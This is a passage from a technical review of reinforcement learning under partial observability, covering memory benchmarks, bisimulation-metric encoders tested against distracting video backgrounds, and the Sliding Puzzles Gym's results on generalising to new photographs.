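They illustrate this with a one-player version of the game Battleship, in which the agent fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. A second version shows a grid of all previous hits and misses, which is everything a perfect memory could provide. A third also shows the ships. An agent with memory playing the hardest version could in principle do as well as an agent playing the second, but usually not as well as one playing the third, because remembering past shots doesn't reveal where an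 untouched ship lies. Comparing the memory agent only with one that sees the ships would make its memory look worse than it is.

Their benchmark, POBAX, applies the idea to tasks that include mazes, simulated robots seen in single images and a version of the survival game Crafter with the player's inventory cropped out. Tao and colleagues tested three algorithms with memory, using 30 runs for each task. Two were based on recurrent networks and one on a transformer, which uses a fixed window of past inputs. All three did better than the agent that saw only the current observation and worse than the one with more information. This is good evidence that memory was filling in missing information. But POBAX trains and evaluates agents on the same kinds of tasks, so it doesn't test whether memory helps an agent that meets images it can't interpret.

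A harder test is to change the goal after training. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) studies agents that first learn from recorded behaviour without rewards. The agent then receives a new task, specified by rewards for some recorded examples, and must produce a policy without further training. The paper starts from forward-backward representations (FB), a method whose forward part predicts where a course of action will lead and whose backward part infers the task from the rewarded examples. With incomplete observations, the agent can misjudge its state, the task, or both.

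Jeen and colleagues added a recurrent network to each part and to the policy, so that each could use the last 32 observations and actions. They trained agents to control three simulated bodies from lists of joint measurements, not images. The "noisy" version added random noise to these measurements, and the "flickering" version replaced the whole list with zeros 20% of the time. The table gives scores for each body, averaged over four tasks and five runs. The "stacked" agent received the last four observations and actions together. The last column is for FB trained with the true state.

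| Body and disturbance | No memory | Stacked | Recurrent memory | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, flickering | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
| Quadruped, noisy | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Walker, flickering | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Walker, noisy | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |
| Cheetah, flickering | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |
| Cheetah, noisy | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |

Memory recovered nearly all of the loss on Quadruped and much of it on the flickering Walker. On Cheetah, the agent without memory scored higher than the other two, although the differences from recurrent memory were no larger than roughly the variation between runs. Access to the true state raised the score there by around 260 to 290 points, so there was plenty of room for improvement that these memory agents didn't achieve. A task can therefore be memory improvable, in Tao and colleagues' sense, even if a particular kind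 of memory doesn't improve performance on it.

In a second experiment, Jeen and colleagues changed the bodies' mass and damping without telling the agent. They trained it at 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal values and tested it at 1 and 2 times. At double the normal values, which lay outside the training range, recurrent memory raised the score from 333 to 704 on Quadruped, from 369 to 586 on Cheetah and from 316 to 478 on Walker. At normal values it helped only on Quadruped, where the score rose from 551 to 767. This experiment is closer to the epistemic POMDP, because the agent has to infer the mass and damping from experience, but it tests a change in dynamics rather than a visual shift.

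Hidden information can't explain all the differences in this comparison. On Quadruped at normal values, the score of 767 is higher than the 729 of the agent with the true state. The two agents also learned from different recordings and used different networks, which may have affected their scores. The type of memory matters too. In a test on the flickering Walker, replacing the recurrent network with a transformer or a state-space model, another design for processing sequences, lowered performance, and training collapsed when both the forward and backward parts used one of these replacements.

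### Would better encoders be enough?

One objection to the epistemic POMDP is that an agent misses information in its observations only because its encoder is weak. An agent that could read every new map and recognise every new picture would not need to look for more information or guess again. On this view, the invariance methods in the previous section already address the real problem.

Ghosh and colleagues accept part of this. If one policy is optimal in every world that fits the training data, the agent can follow it without knowing which world it is in, and ordinary reinforcement learning is enough. But they reply that limited data will generally leave some errors, whatever the encoder, and that the usual training objective treats the agent's interpretation of an observation as certain. Better representations therefore can't fully solve the problem, and the policy also has to cope when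 the network interprets an observation wrongly.

In the made-up guessing case, raising accuracy on new pictures from 80% to 95% cuts the average penalty for stubborn guessing from 4 to 1. Switching to elimination at 80% accuracy gives the same reduction, and using both remedies brings the penalty down to 0.25. A better encoder therefore helps a lot, but at any accuracy below 100%, an agent that changes its answer after a mistake incurs a quarter of the penalty of one that doesn't.

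How much this matters for a visual shift depends on whether the agent can notice a mistake and try again. A robot in a repainted kitchen may reach for a patch of wallpaper that looks like a cup, find its hand empty and try somewhere else. If it knocks a glass off the shelf instead, remembering the mistake won't undo it, and only a more accurate encoder or a more cautious policy could have prevented it.

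## Measuring whether encoders filter out distractions

When an agent fails against a new background, its return doesn't show whether the encoder failed to filter out the background or the policy misused a good representation. Luo and colleagues therefore directly measured the encoders of methods designed to remove distractions by learning a bisimulation metric. They modelled each test as an exogenous block MDP with a task-relevant part s and irrelevant noise ξ.

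### A distance that ignores the ducks

A bisimulation metric turns the yes-or-no bisimulation relation into a distance. With the usual weights, the distance between observations x₁ and x₂ is

d(x₁, x₂) = maxₐ [ |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γ W(d)(P(· | x₁, a), P(· | x₂, a)) ].

The first term compares immediate rewards, and the second compares the distributions over next observations. W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W is the least average distance one has to move the sand to turn one pile into the other. The distance between any two observations is measured by d itself, so d appears on both sides of the equation. One can solve it by starting with every distance at zero and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

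For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose one state earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and another earns 0. Their distance satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so it is 10. If two earlier states earn the same reward, but one leads to the first state and the other to the second, they are 0.9 × 10 = 9 apart.

Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric removes exogenous noise completely. Two pictures of the same spot on the park path, one with the ducks on the left and one with the ducks on the right, start at distance zero, like every other pair. Their rewards are equal because rewards depend only on s and the action. For the second term, we can pair each possible next picture from the first scene with one from the second in which the walker is in the same place, because the ducks don't affect the walker. These pairs all had distance zero in the previous round, so the second term is zero, and so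 is the new distance. The same argument applies in every later round. An encoder whose distances match the metric must therefore give both pictures the same code.

### What changes in practice

The maximum over actions is intractable when actions are continuous, as in a robot's motors. It can also separate two states because of an action that no sensible agent would take. Practical methods therefore use a policy-dependent metric, which compares the average rewards and transitions under the current policy.

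This version removes the noise if the policy also ignores it, but even an optimal policy may depend on the noise. Suppose an agent can take 9 points now or 10 points one step later, with no further rewards after either choice. With γ = 0.9, both choices are worth 9, so a policy that takes the 9 points when the ducks are on the left and waits when they are on the right is optimal. Yet the policy-dependent metric puts the two pictures 18 apart, with 9 from the difference in immediate rewards and 0.9 × 10 from the difference in rewards one step later.

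The policy-dependent metric can also merge states that it should separate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states in which the policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1. The action with reward 1 is different in each state, but the average reward is ½ in both, so the metric puts them at distance zero. Their revised metric separates the two states by averaging the reward differences over all pairs of actions, which gives a reward term of ½. However, comparing one of these states with itself also gives ½, so the revised metric also separates two renderings of the same state.

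Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) comes from the work on stacked frames and invariant representations by Zhang and colleagues. It draws pairs of past experiences and trains the encoder φ to minimise

J(φ) = ( ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂) )².

P̂₁ and P̂₂ are a learned model's predictions of the next codes. Each is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviations σ, for which one form of the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula:

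W₂ = √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²).

If the rewards are 1.0 and 0.4, the predicted means are 2 apart, the spreads are equal and γ = 0.99, the target distance is 0.6 + 1.98 = 2.58. Training pulls the two codes together if they are further apart than this and pushes them apart if they are closer.

This target differs even from the policy-dependent metric in several ways. The rewards are single samples from a replay buffer, which stores experience from earlier policies. If the agent took different actions at two renderings of one state, the rewards may differ, and the loss then pushes the two codes apart. The transition model also makes errors. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, add that DBC mixes two kinds of distance, so the existing proofs that a unique metric exists don't cover it.

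Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also describe two ways training can break down. Before the agent finds any reward, all images can collapse to the same code, which is the weakness Efroni and colleagues pointed out in bisimulation itself. If the model instead predicts codes further apart than the real ones, each update can raise the next target, and the codes grow without limit. True distances can't exceed the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong use this bound to cap the length of the codes. Luo and colleagues call this version DBC-normed. To concentrate on the metric, they left out the original method's other additions, a curiosity reward and a loss for predicting actions.

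The remaining three methods in the study approximate the metric differently. MICo compares one sampled next observation from each side, which avoids the Wasserstein calculation. But if a state leads with equal probability to two states one unit apart, two independent samples differ half the time, so the state has an average transition distance of ½ from itself. SimSR scales every code to length 1 and compares codes by the angle between them. RAP corrects the reward term for the randomness of the policy, using

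|average reward₁ − average reward₂| = √( E[(r₁ − r₂)²] − Var(r₁) − Var(r₂) ).

For two renderings of a state where the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, this correctly gives √(½ − ¼ − ¼) = 0.

### Seven agents and 370 configurations

Luo and colleagues compared the five metric methods with plain SAC and with DeepMDP, which extends SAC by predicting the reward and the next code from the current code and action. Predicting the next code is called self-prediction because the encoder produces both the input and the target. DBC, DBC-normed and RAP include both prediction tasks alongside their metric losses, and SimSR includes self-prediction. DeepMDP is therefore close to DBC without the metric.

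All seven agents use SAC as the underlying algorithm and learn tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, where a score runs from 0 to 1,000. The 370 configurations break down as follows:

| Observations | Tasks | Noise settings | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements plus random numbers | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Measurements and random numbers mixed together | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Images, same noise distribution at test | 14 | 6 | 84 |
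| Images, unseen backgrounds at test | 14 | 4 | 56 |

In the mixed setting, every number the agent receives combines real measurements with noise. For one measurement s and one noise value ξ, the agent might receive s + ξ and s − ξ. Averaging the two recovers s exactly, so nothing is hidden, but the encoder has to learn the calculation. The actual tests use a random invertible matrix to mix the measurements with 32 noise values.

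The six image backgrounds are the original clean one, a grey still, a colour still, a grey video, a colour video, and random noise redrawn for every background pixel at every step. The robot stays visible in front of the background, which covers between 92.6% and 99.7% of the picture, depending on the task. The videos are ten-second clips filmed while driving, with 817 for training and 90 others for the tests on unseen backgrounds.

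### The denoising factor

To measure filtering directly, Luo and colleagues use the fact that a simulator can show one robot pose in front of many backgrounds. Let Pos be the average distance between the codes of two observations that share s but have different noise. Let Neg be the average distance between the codes of two observations drawn independently from those the agent meets under its policy. The denoising factor is

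DF = (Neg − Pos) ÷ (Neg + Pos).

If unrelated observations are 2.0 apart on average and two renderings of one state are 0.5 apart, DF = 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. An encoder that ignores the noise completely has Pos = 0 and scores 1. A score of 0 means that changing only the background moves the code as far as switching to an unrelated observation. Multiplying every code by ten does not change the score, so one can compare encoders that work on different scales.

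A high score doesn't guarantee a useful encoder. An encoder that recorded only whether a robot was upright or fallen would score a perfect 1, as long as the agent encountered both cases, but no policy could use its output to learn to run. The factor therefore needs to be read together with the return. It also depends on which states the policy visits, so it is measured on different states for agents that behave differently.

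The isolated setting deals with this second problem. An ordinary SAC agent acts in the environment using its own encoder, while a separate, isolated encoder learns from the same experience using only the metric loss. Because the isolated encoder doesn't influence the agent's actions, all methods train on comparable experience. If a method needs a transition model, the model learns from the isolated encoder's codes but can't change that encoder. The isolated encoder's denoising factor therefore shows what the metric loss achieves alone.

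### Returns with moving backgrounds

The table gives the mean score over the 14 image tasks, calculated from Luo and colleagues' results for each task. Here the noise comes from the same distribution in training and testing.

| Method | Clean | Grey video | Colour video | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
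| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

With a grey video, SAC loses only 21 points and DeepMDP loses 38, although neither uses a metric loss. DBC loses 225 and has the lowest mean in every column. Independent pixel noise is the hardest background for most methods, which surprised Luo and colleagues. They mention an earlier study of Atari games in which natural video was harder than Gaussian noise, and suggest that the difference may come from the games.

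RAP has the best mean on clean backgrounds, grey video and pixel noise, but its metric may not be the reason. RAP kept the settings from its published implementation, including a larger latent code and a lower learning rate than most of the other agents. Luo and colleagues note that one of these settings almost disables metric learning. Much of RAP's advantage also comes from a single task, in which an arm reaches for a target. With grey video, RAP scored 972 on this task and SAC scored 314, a gap that accounts for about two thirds of RAP's lead over SAC in the mean.

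The image results come from five runs per setting, and scores on individual tasks can be very uncertain. On a task where the agent moves a point mass to a target, SAC scored 327 with a clean background and 884 with grey video. The video probably did not help, since the 95% interval for the clean score is plus or minus 556. Small differences between means in the table are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

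With physical measurements, where each setting had 12 runs, SimSR led on most tasks. At the highest noise level, it scored 885 on a hard task of turning an object with a finger, while the next best method scored 415. SimSR's success is odd if performance depends on an accurate metric, because its distance can't exceed 2, whereas the distances it is supposed to match can reach 100 or more with the rewards and discount in these tasks.

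### Normalisation and self-prediction

Luo and colleagues looked for other explanations in six of the measurement tasks, ranging from easy to hard. One candidate was SimSR's fixed code length, so they gave the other methods layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a code's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the learned scale and shift, the codes (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the size of the original numbers no longer matters.

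The extra normalisation improved DeepMDP greatly. At the highest noise level, its score rose from 381 to 891 for making a four-legged robot run and from 168 to 926 on the hard finger task. Its mean over the six tasks rose from 364 to 790, slightly above the 776 that SimSR scored without the extra normalisation. SAC improved from 435 to 546, and DBC only from 226 to 312. SimSR, which already normalises its codes, hardly changed. The image encoders of most methods had layer normalisation from the start, and removing it substantially lowered every method's scores.

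Self-prediction was the other main ingredient. When Luo and colleagues prevented this loss from shaping SimSR's encoder, performance fell clearly on the noisy measurement tasks. The most direct evidence came from the isolated setting, where encoders trained only on a metric loss filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't raise the denoising factor, and adding reward prediction helped only a little. MICo's factor stayed low, as one would expect, since its target distance between two renderings of the same state can be above zero.

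This comparison used noise drawn afresh at every step, which favours self-prediction. The current noise doesn't help predict the next code, so the loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it. With a video, keeping the current background does help predict the next code if the codes already contain some of it. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* makes a related point about DBC, whose loss can capture noise that is correlated over time because it relies on a predictive transition model. The scores in front of colour videos fit this explanation but don't prove it. DeepMDP fell from 699 to 560, while SAC, which has no self-prediction loss, lost only 30 points.

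The mixed measurements were harder than a list with random numbers added, because a network can remove noise that arrives in separate inputs by setting their weights to zero. All seven agents got much worse as the noise in the mixed measurements grew, even with layer normalisation, though DeepMDP and SimSR held up better than the rest.

### Backgrounds the agent has never seen

All seven methods did badly when a still background, grey or coloured, changed between training and testing. In training, one image fills the background for the whole run and in every parallel copy of the task. The agent gets no evidence that the background can change, so it is in the same position as an agent trained on a single renderer. Luo and colleagues also attribute the failure to the lack of variety in a still image.

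The exact metric would still treat the old and new images alike if they shared the same state s. But training fits the encoder to the metric only on the images in the data, so it doesn't determine how the encoder responds to new ones, as with the decoders for the painted doors.

Video backgrounds give the agent more to learn from, because each parallel copy of the task uses about 1,000 frames from four or five clips, so the agent sees the same pose in front of many scenes. Even SAC scored only slightly lower on unseen grey videos than on familiar ones. Unseen colour videos caused a much larger drop. This may be because the robot is coloured, so an encoder can pick it out by colour alone from a grey scene but not from a coloured one.

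### What grey video can support

Grey video backgrounds were the standard test in this line of work, and Luo and colleagues found that some papers show colour backgrounds in their figures but used grey ones in their experiments. Their results make success on this test weak evidence for metric learning. If SAC does nearly as well with a grey video background as with a clean one, the metric may contribute nothing to a metric method's success on the same test.

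The original DBC results were narrower. Zhang and colleagues found that, with natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than DeepMDP and methods based on image reconstruction or contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to tell related observations from unrelated ones. They didn't include plain SAC in that comparison. In a separate test, they trained DBC with moving circles in the background and then tested it with videos, but compared it only with a baseline trained on videos. Luo and colleagues didn't test reconstruction or contrastive methods, so DBC's advantage over those may well be real, but its advantage over DeepMDP did not hold in their larger comparison.

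Earlier studies had found signs of this. In Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's tests with video backgrounds, their full method clearly beat DBC but learned only slightly faster than SAC. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of six tasks in which a simple agent with reward prediction and self-prediction outperformed DBC.

One result from the DBC paper does favour the metric over both baselines. In a realistic driving simulator with changing light and weather, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP. Each method had three runs, and Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment. Their own tasks are mostly locomotion, with some balancing, reaching and object control, and every agent is built on SAC. A metric loss might be more useful in driving, in games with discrete actions, or with a different learning algorithm. The agents also kept settings that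 earlier researchers had tuned for clean or grey backgrounds, so some methods might improve if retuned for the harder noise.

Metric losses also take time to compute. On images, an update took 1.44 times as long for DeepMDP as for SAC, 1.53 times for MICo and about twice as long for DBC, DBC-normed and RAP. To justify the extra time, a metric method has to outperform an agent with the same normalisation and self-prediction but no metric loss. Newer work needs the same comparison, including *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which adds a policy-dependent bisimulation loss to a model that already learns by predicting its own future codes.

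## One puzzle with many pictures in the Sliding Puzzles Gym

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPGym, a benchmark based on the 8-puzzle, a 3×3 frame with eight sliding tiles and one gap. The tiles carry pieces of a photograph instead of numbers, and the agent has to slide them until the photograph is whole. An ideal encoder would discard a video playing behind a simulated robot, but in SPGym the changing picture is the only thing that reveals the state.

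### The puzzle and its renderer

The latent state is the arrangement of the tiles. Eight tiles and a gap fit into nine cells in 9! = 362,880 ways, but sliding can reach only half of them, or 181,440. Each slide swaps a tile with the gap, and returning the gap to its home corner always takes an even number of slides. So when the gap is in that corner, the reachable arrangements are those an even number of swaps away from the solved one. *PACE* (2026), a study of decision timing, also uses this parity rule. According to *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), no reachable arrangement is more than 31 moves from the solution.

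De Oliveira and colleagues write the task as a POMDP, which in the notation used so far is (Z, A, X, p, q, R, ρ). Z contains the 181,440 arrangements, and A contains the four directions in which a tile can slide into the gap. The transitions p are deterministic, and ρ makes every starting arrangement equally likely. Each training run begins by drawing a pool of n photographs. At the start of each episode, the environment picks one photograph from the pool and uses it throughout. The renderer cuts the photograph into patches and lays them out to match the current arrangement.

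Strictly, the latent state also includes the photograph, because the rendered image depends on which one the episode uses. The full latent state is a pair (z, i) of arrangement and photograph, with 181,440 × n possible pairs. One can equally call the photograph the context of a contextual MDP.

The reward is

R = +1 if the puzzle is solved, −1 if the move is impossible, and −D otherwise.

D adds up how far the tiles are from home, counting rows plus columns, and divides by a constant that comes to 42 for a 3×3 grid. Tiles that are 21 steps from home in total therefore cost the agent 0.5 per move, and shorter solutions earn more. The photograph doesn't enter into the reward at all. (The public software may differ from the paper here. Its description, *Sliding Puzzles Gym Environment*, lists a default of +10 for solving the puzzle.)

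### A photograph and its scrambled copy

Whether the puzzle is a block MDP depends on the pool of photographs. Different photographs almost never share patches, so in an ordinary pool each image can come from only one arrangement of one photograph, as the block assumption requires. The tiles also have no velocity, so a single frame is enough to determine the state.

The assumption fails if the pool contains both a photograph and a scrambled copy of it, because the same image and action can then lead to different rewards. Suppose the copy has the top three patches rotated one place to the left. If the photograph's patches are numbered 1 to 8, row by row, and the gap is written as 0, the photograph is solved at 123/456/780 and the copy at 231/456/780. The agent sees 231/456/708 and slides patch 8 to the left. If the puzzle uses the copy, this move solves it, the reward is +1 and the episode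 ends. If it uses the original, the top three patches are still a total of four steps from their correct places, so the reward is −4/42, or about −0.1, and the episode continues.

Every image from this pool can represent two different puzzle states, because moving three patches in a circle amounts to two swaps, and sliding can undo an even number of swaps. A copy with only two patches swapped would not create this ambiguity. With the gap in its home position, the original would produce only even orders of the patches and the copy only odd ones, so the two would never look alike.

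Extra frames can't resolve the ambiguity, since the same moves produce the same images for both pictures. The ambiguity is still less harmful than in the two-colour door, because a reactive policy can follow a loop of moves that passes through both finished images. The episode ends when the agent reaches the right one, so it solves every puzzle but wastes some moves.

Even a single photograph can violate the assumption. If it shows an object against pure white and three patches are blank, cycling the positions of those three changes the arrangement but not the image. With only two blank patches the assumption still holds, because sliding can't swap only those two.

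### A picture the agent has to read

The photograph has some features of a distractor. Actions don't change it, it doesn't affect the reward, and the best move in a given arrangement is the same for every photograph. All renderings of one arrangement are bisimilar, so an ideal encoder would keep only the arrangement.

But the agent can't ignore the photograph when working out where the tiles are, as it could ignore a video background, because the pixels that show the tiles' positions also make up the picture. A patch of brown fur might belong in the top left corner of one photograph and in the centre of another.

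An agent could deal with this in two ways. It could recognise the photograph and recall where each patch belongs, which works only for photographs it has trained on. Or it could work out how the patches fit together by matching edges and guessing what the whole scene looks like, as a person does with a jigsaw. This would also work for new photographs.

### Augmentation, contrast and a world model

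De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO, SAC and DreamerV3, and added several representation-learning methods to SAC. The simplest, RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data), alters the images in the agent's stored experience before each update. After trying several alterations, they chose to turn an image grey 20% of the time and then shuffle its colour channels. Neither change moves a tile, so the right action stays the same.

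CURL adds contrastive learning. It makes an altered version x⁺ of each image x, and trains the encoder f to pick out x⁺ from among other images x⁻ in the batch by minimising

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) ÷ ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ) ].

The dot product measures similarity, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 to the true partner and 0.3 to each of two others gives the partner a share of about 79%, for a loss of 0.24. In this puzzle, information about which photograph an image came from helps the encoder tell it apart from most others in the batch, so the loss rewards keeping that information even though it is irrelevant to the right move. De Oliveira and colleagues similarly suspect that CURL favours features of the whole image over the details of tiles.

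DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The model compresses each image into a code, predicts the next code and reward, and learns to reconstruct the image from its code. The policy trains on sequences that the model generates, which are 15 steps long in this setup.

### From one photograph to a hundred

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Agents trained for up to 10 million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per episode. Training stopped early if an agent solved 100 episodes in a row. The main measure was the number of steps an agent needed to reach an 80% success rate. The table gives means over five runs, in millions of steps.

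| Agent | 1 photograph | 5 photographs | 10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.75 | 7.80 | 9.73 |
| SAC | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.03 |
| SAC with RAD | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| SAC with CURL | 0.46 | 1.56 | 5.24 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 1.44 |

The paper's text ranks DreamerV3 above every PPO and SAC variant at all pool sizes, but these figures, from its main table, contradict that ranking. SAC with RAD was fastest at all three sizes, and plain SAC also beat DreamerV3 on 1 and 5 photographs.

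DreamerV3 performed better with large pools of photographs than the other two standard agents, PPO and SAC. PPO's success rate at the end of training was 86% with 5 photographs, 47% with 10 and 12% with 20. SAC still solved 98% of puzzles with 20 photographs, but 47% with 30 and 7% with 50. DreamerV3 solved 99% with 30, 87% with 50 and 29% with 100. De Oliveira and colleagues didn't run RAD on more than 10 photographs, so it is unclear whether its lead over DreamerV3 would have lasted. Comparing agents by number of steps also leaves out computing time. A DreamerV3 run took about 20 hours on their machine, against about 2 for SAC with or without RAD.

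The main table and the appendix give different figures for some methods. The main table's figure for SAC with 10 photographs may be a copying error, because the appendix gives 1.65 million steps for SAC and lists 2.03 million, with the same margin of error, for SAC with an autoencoder. The difference is larger for DBC, the bisimulation method. In the main table it needs 2.13 million steps with 10 photographs, about as many as SAC, but in the appendix it never reaches 80% and finishes at 2%. Runs that never reached 80% apparently count as 10 million steps, so averages near 10 million, such as PPO's 9.73 million, are too low.

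CURL and other added methods could also do better than these weak results suggest, because De Oliveira and colleagues mostly kept published settings to see how methods perform with little adjustment. They tuned SAC's randomness on pools of one photograph and the image alterations on pools of five. Each of the five runs drew its own photographs, so an easy or difficult pool could noticeably shift an average.

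### Reading the arrangement with a linear probe

De Oliveira and colleagues used linear probes to check whether slow learning was correlated with poor encoders. They froze the encoder of a trained PPO or SAC agent and trained a single-layer classifier to predict the tile arrangement from the encoder's output. Because this classifier can only learn a linear mapping, high accuracy means that the tile positions are easy to read from that output.

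For plain SAC, probe accuracy fell from 100% with one photograph to 93% with 10, 81% with 20 and 56% with 50. Across all methods and pool sizes, probe accuracy correlated negatively (−0.81) with the number of steps to 80% success, so agents whose encoders had higher probe accuracy generally learned faster.

Much of this correlation could come from pool size, because adding photographs both lowers probe accuracy and slows learning. The relationship is less clear within one pool size. With 10 photographs, the probes reached 89.7% accuracy for RAD and 89.5% for CURL, yet CURL needed more than six times as many steps. Plain SAC reached 93.3% but still learned more slowly than RAD. An encoder that probes can read accurately may be necessary for fast learning, but probe accuracy doesn't explain which method was fastest here.

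### Altered photographs and new ones

De Oliveira and colleagues then tested PPO and SAC agents under two visual shifts. The easier one altered the training photographs, for example by cropping them, inverting their brightness or changing their colours. The harder one used unseen photographs from the same ImageNet set. The percentages of puzzles solved by plain SAC were as follows.

| Photographs in training | Training photographs | Altered | Unseen |
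|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 58 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 46 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 98 | 35 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 47 | 19 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 7 | 6 | 0.0 |

Success on altered photographs usually fell as the pool grew, although plain SAC and PPO both did slightly better with 5 photographs than with 1. The last two rows are weak evidence about generalisation, because when an agent solves only 7% of its training puzzles, its success rate can hardly fall further. The fall is more convincing where training success stayed at 100%. SAC with RAD dropped from 62% with one photograph to 30% with 10, and SAC with CURL from 76% to 37%. RAD's result is surprising, since the test alterations included grey images and shuffled colours, and RAD had trained on both. Plain SAC had trained on neither but scored higher with 10 photographs, at 46%, though the margins of error overlap.

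No agent solved more than 1.3% of puzzles made from unseen photographs, and that figure has a margin of error of 2.6 points. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the rare successes to puzzles that started nearly solved. If the starting arrangement is uniformly random and the agent picks its moves at random, every arrangement remains equally likely at every step, so the chance of being at the solution at any one step is 1 in 181,440. Over 1,000 steps, random play therefore solves at most about 0.55% of puzzles. PPO's scores, between 0 and 0.9%, are hard to distinguish from that.

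The paper's text also says that agents trained on up to 100 photographs failed completely on new ones. However, only DreamerV3 was trained on 100, and the appendix says that the generalisation tests were not computed for DreamerV3. The clearest published case is therefore SAC trained on 20 photographs, which solved 98% of its training puzzles and none of the new ones.

### What did the agents memorise?

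De Oliveira and colleagues interpret these failures as a sign that agents memorise visual patterns. They are more cautious in their conference slides, where they write that agents "seem to memorize" specific features.

The agents can't have memorised whole images. Fifty photographs give about 9.07 million possible puzzle images, and DreamerV3 reached 80% success after an average of 6.62 million steps. Even if every step had shown it a different image, more than a quarter of them would still have been new to it, so it must have learned something that carries over from one arrangement to another.

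The agents also did not learn each photograph from scratch. Learning 10 photographs took 2.03 million steps for SAC, 0.82 million with RAD and 1.44 million for DreamerV3. Starting from scratch each time would have taken ten times as long as learning one photograph, or 3.3, 2.4 and 4.2 million steps. The agents may have learned how to solve the puzzle once and then only had to learn where the patches of each new photograph belong. Such an agent would do well on new arrangements of familiar photographs and fail on new photographs, as SAC did.

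So "memorising" is a reasonable description if it means remembering where patches belong. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that agents fail on large pools because they run out of capacity, but this is less clear. Fifty photographs have only 400 visible patches, while one layer of the SAC encoder has 1.6 million weights. Agents could also fail because they get too little experience of each photograph, or because updates for one photograph undo what they learned about another.

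The agents also may not have been able to learn anything better from these pools. With 20 photographs, an agent can earn full reward by remembering the patches, so training gives it no reason to learn how pictures fit together in general. The same problem arises with decoders that agree on red and blue doors but disagree on orange ones.

Experiments with larger models suggest that learning to fit patches together takes far more than a pool of 100 pictures. In *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025), a pretrained vision-language model solved 0.4% of 3×3 jigsaws before further training and 20.8% after it, and that training included reinforcement learning on 15,600 images. In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) gave leading multimodal models of late 2025 sliding puzzles cut from natural images. Most didn't reliably beat chance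 even when the solution took one move, and none did when it took five. These puzzles are only loosely comparable to SPGym's, because the models had to plan all their moves from the first image, while an SPGym agent sees a new image after every move.

More photographs alone may not be enough. In preliminary experiments, DreamerV3 learned no useful policy from pools of 10,000 to 20,000 images. Almost every image the agent saw in these experiments was new to it, and de Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the reward gave the encoder too little guidance.

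New renderings of the same puzzle are much easier to read when each tile can be identified separately. In *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, Bizzaro and Serafini (2026) used an 8-puzzle with handwritten digits on its tiles, and replaced every digit with another example of the same number at each step. Their encoder learned from 30,000 random moves, without rewards, by predicting its own code for the next observation. On handwriting the encoder had never seen, a linear probe identified about 93% of the cells correctly. A new handwritten 3 looks like other 3s, whereas it may be impossible to tell where a patch of an unfamiliar photograph belongs without looking at its neighbours. The study didn't train an agent to solve the puzzle, but it shows that a small convolutional encoder can cope with new tile images when they resemble the old ones.

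De Oliveira and colleagues stopped successful runs early, partly to test agents before their encoders overfitted badly, but the agents could still improve. When training on a single photograph continued to 10 million steps, PPO's average solution shrank from 214 moves to 31, and DreamerV3's from 126 to 23, close to the optimal average of 22. This comparison measured only the length of solutions, so it doesn't show whether longer training would have made success on altered photographs better or worse.

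An agent can keep some of what it has learned when appearances change. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object in a simulated house, then changed surfaces, lighting, objects and clutter while keeping the floor plan and the goal's location. PPO's success rate fell from 93% to 29%, while the rate for TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned world model, fell from 99% to 54%. A route learned in the old house still leads to the goal in the new one, so an agent can succeed if it recognises enough of its surroundings. In the sliding puzzle, by contrast, a new photograph replaces every patch whose position the agent had learned.

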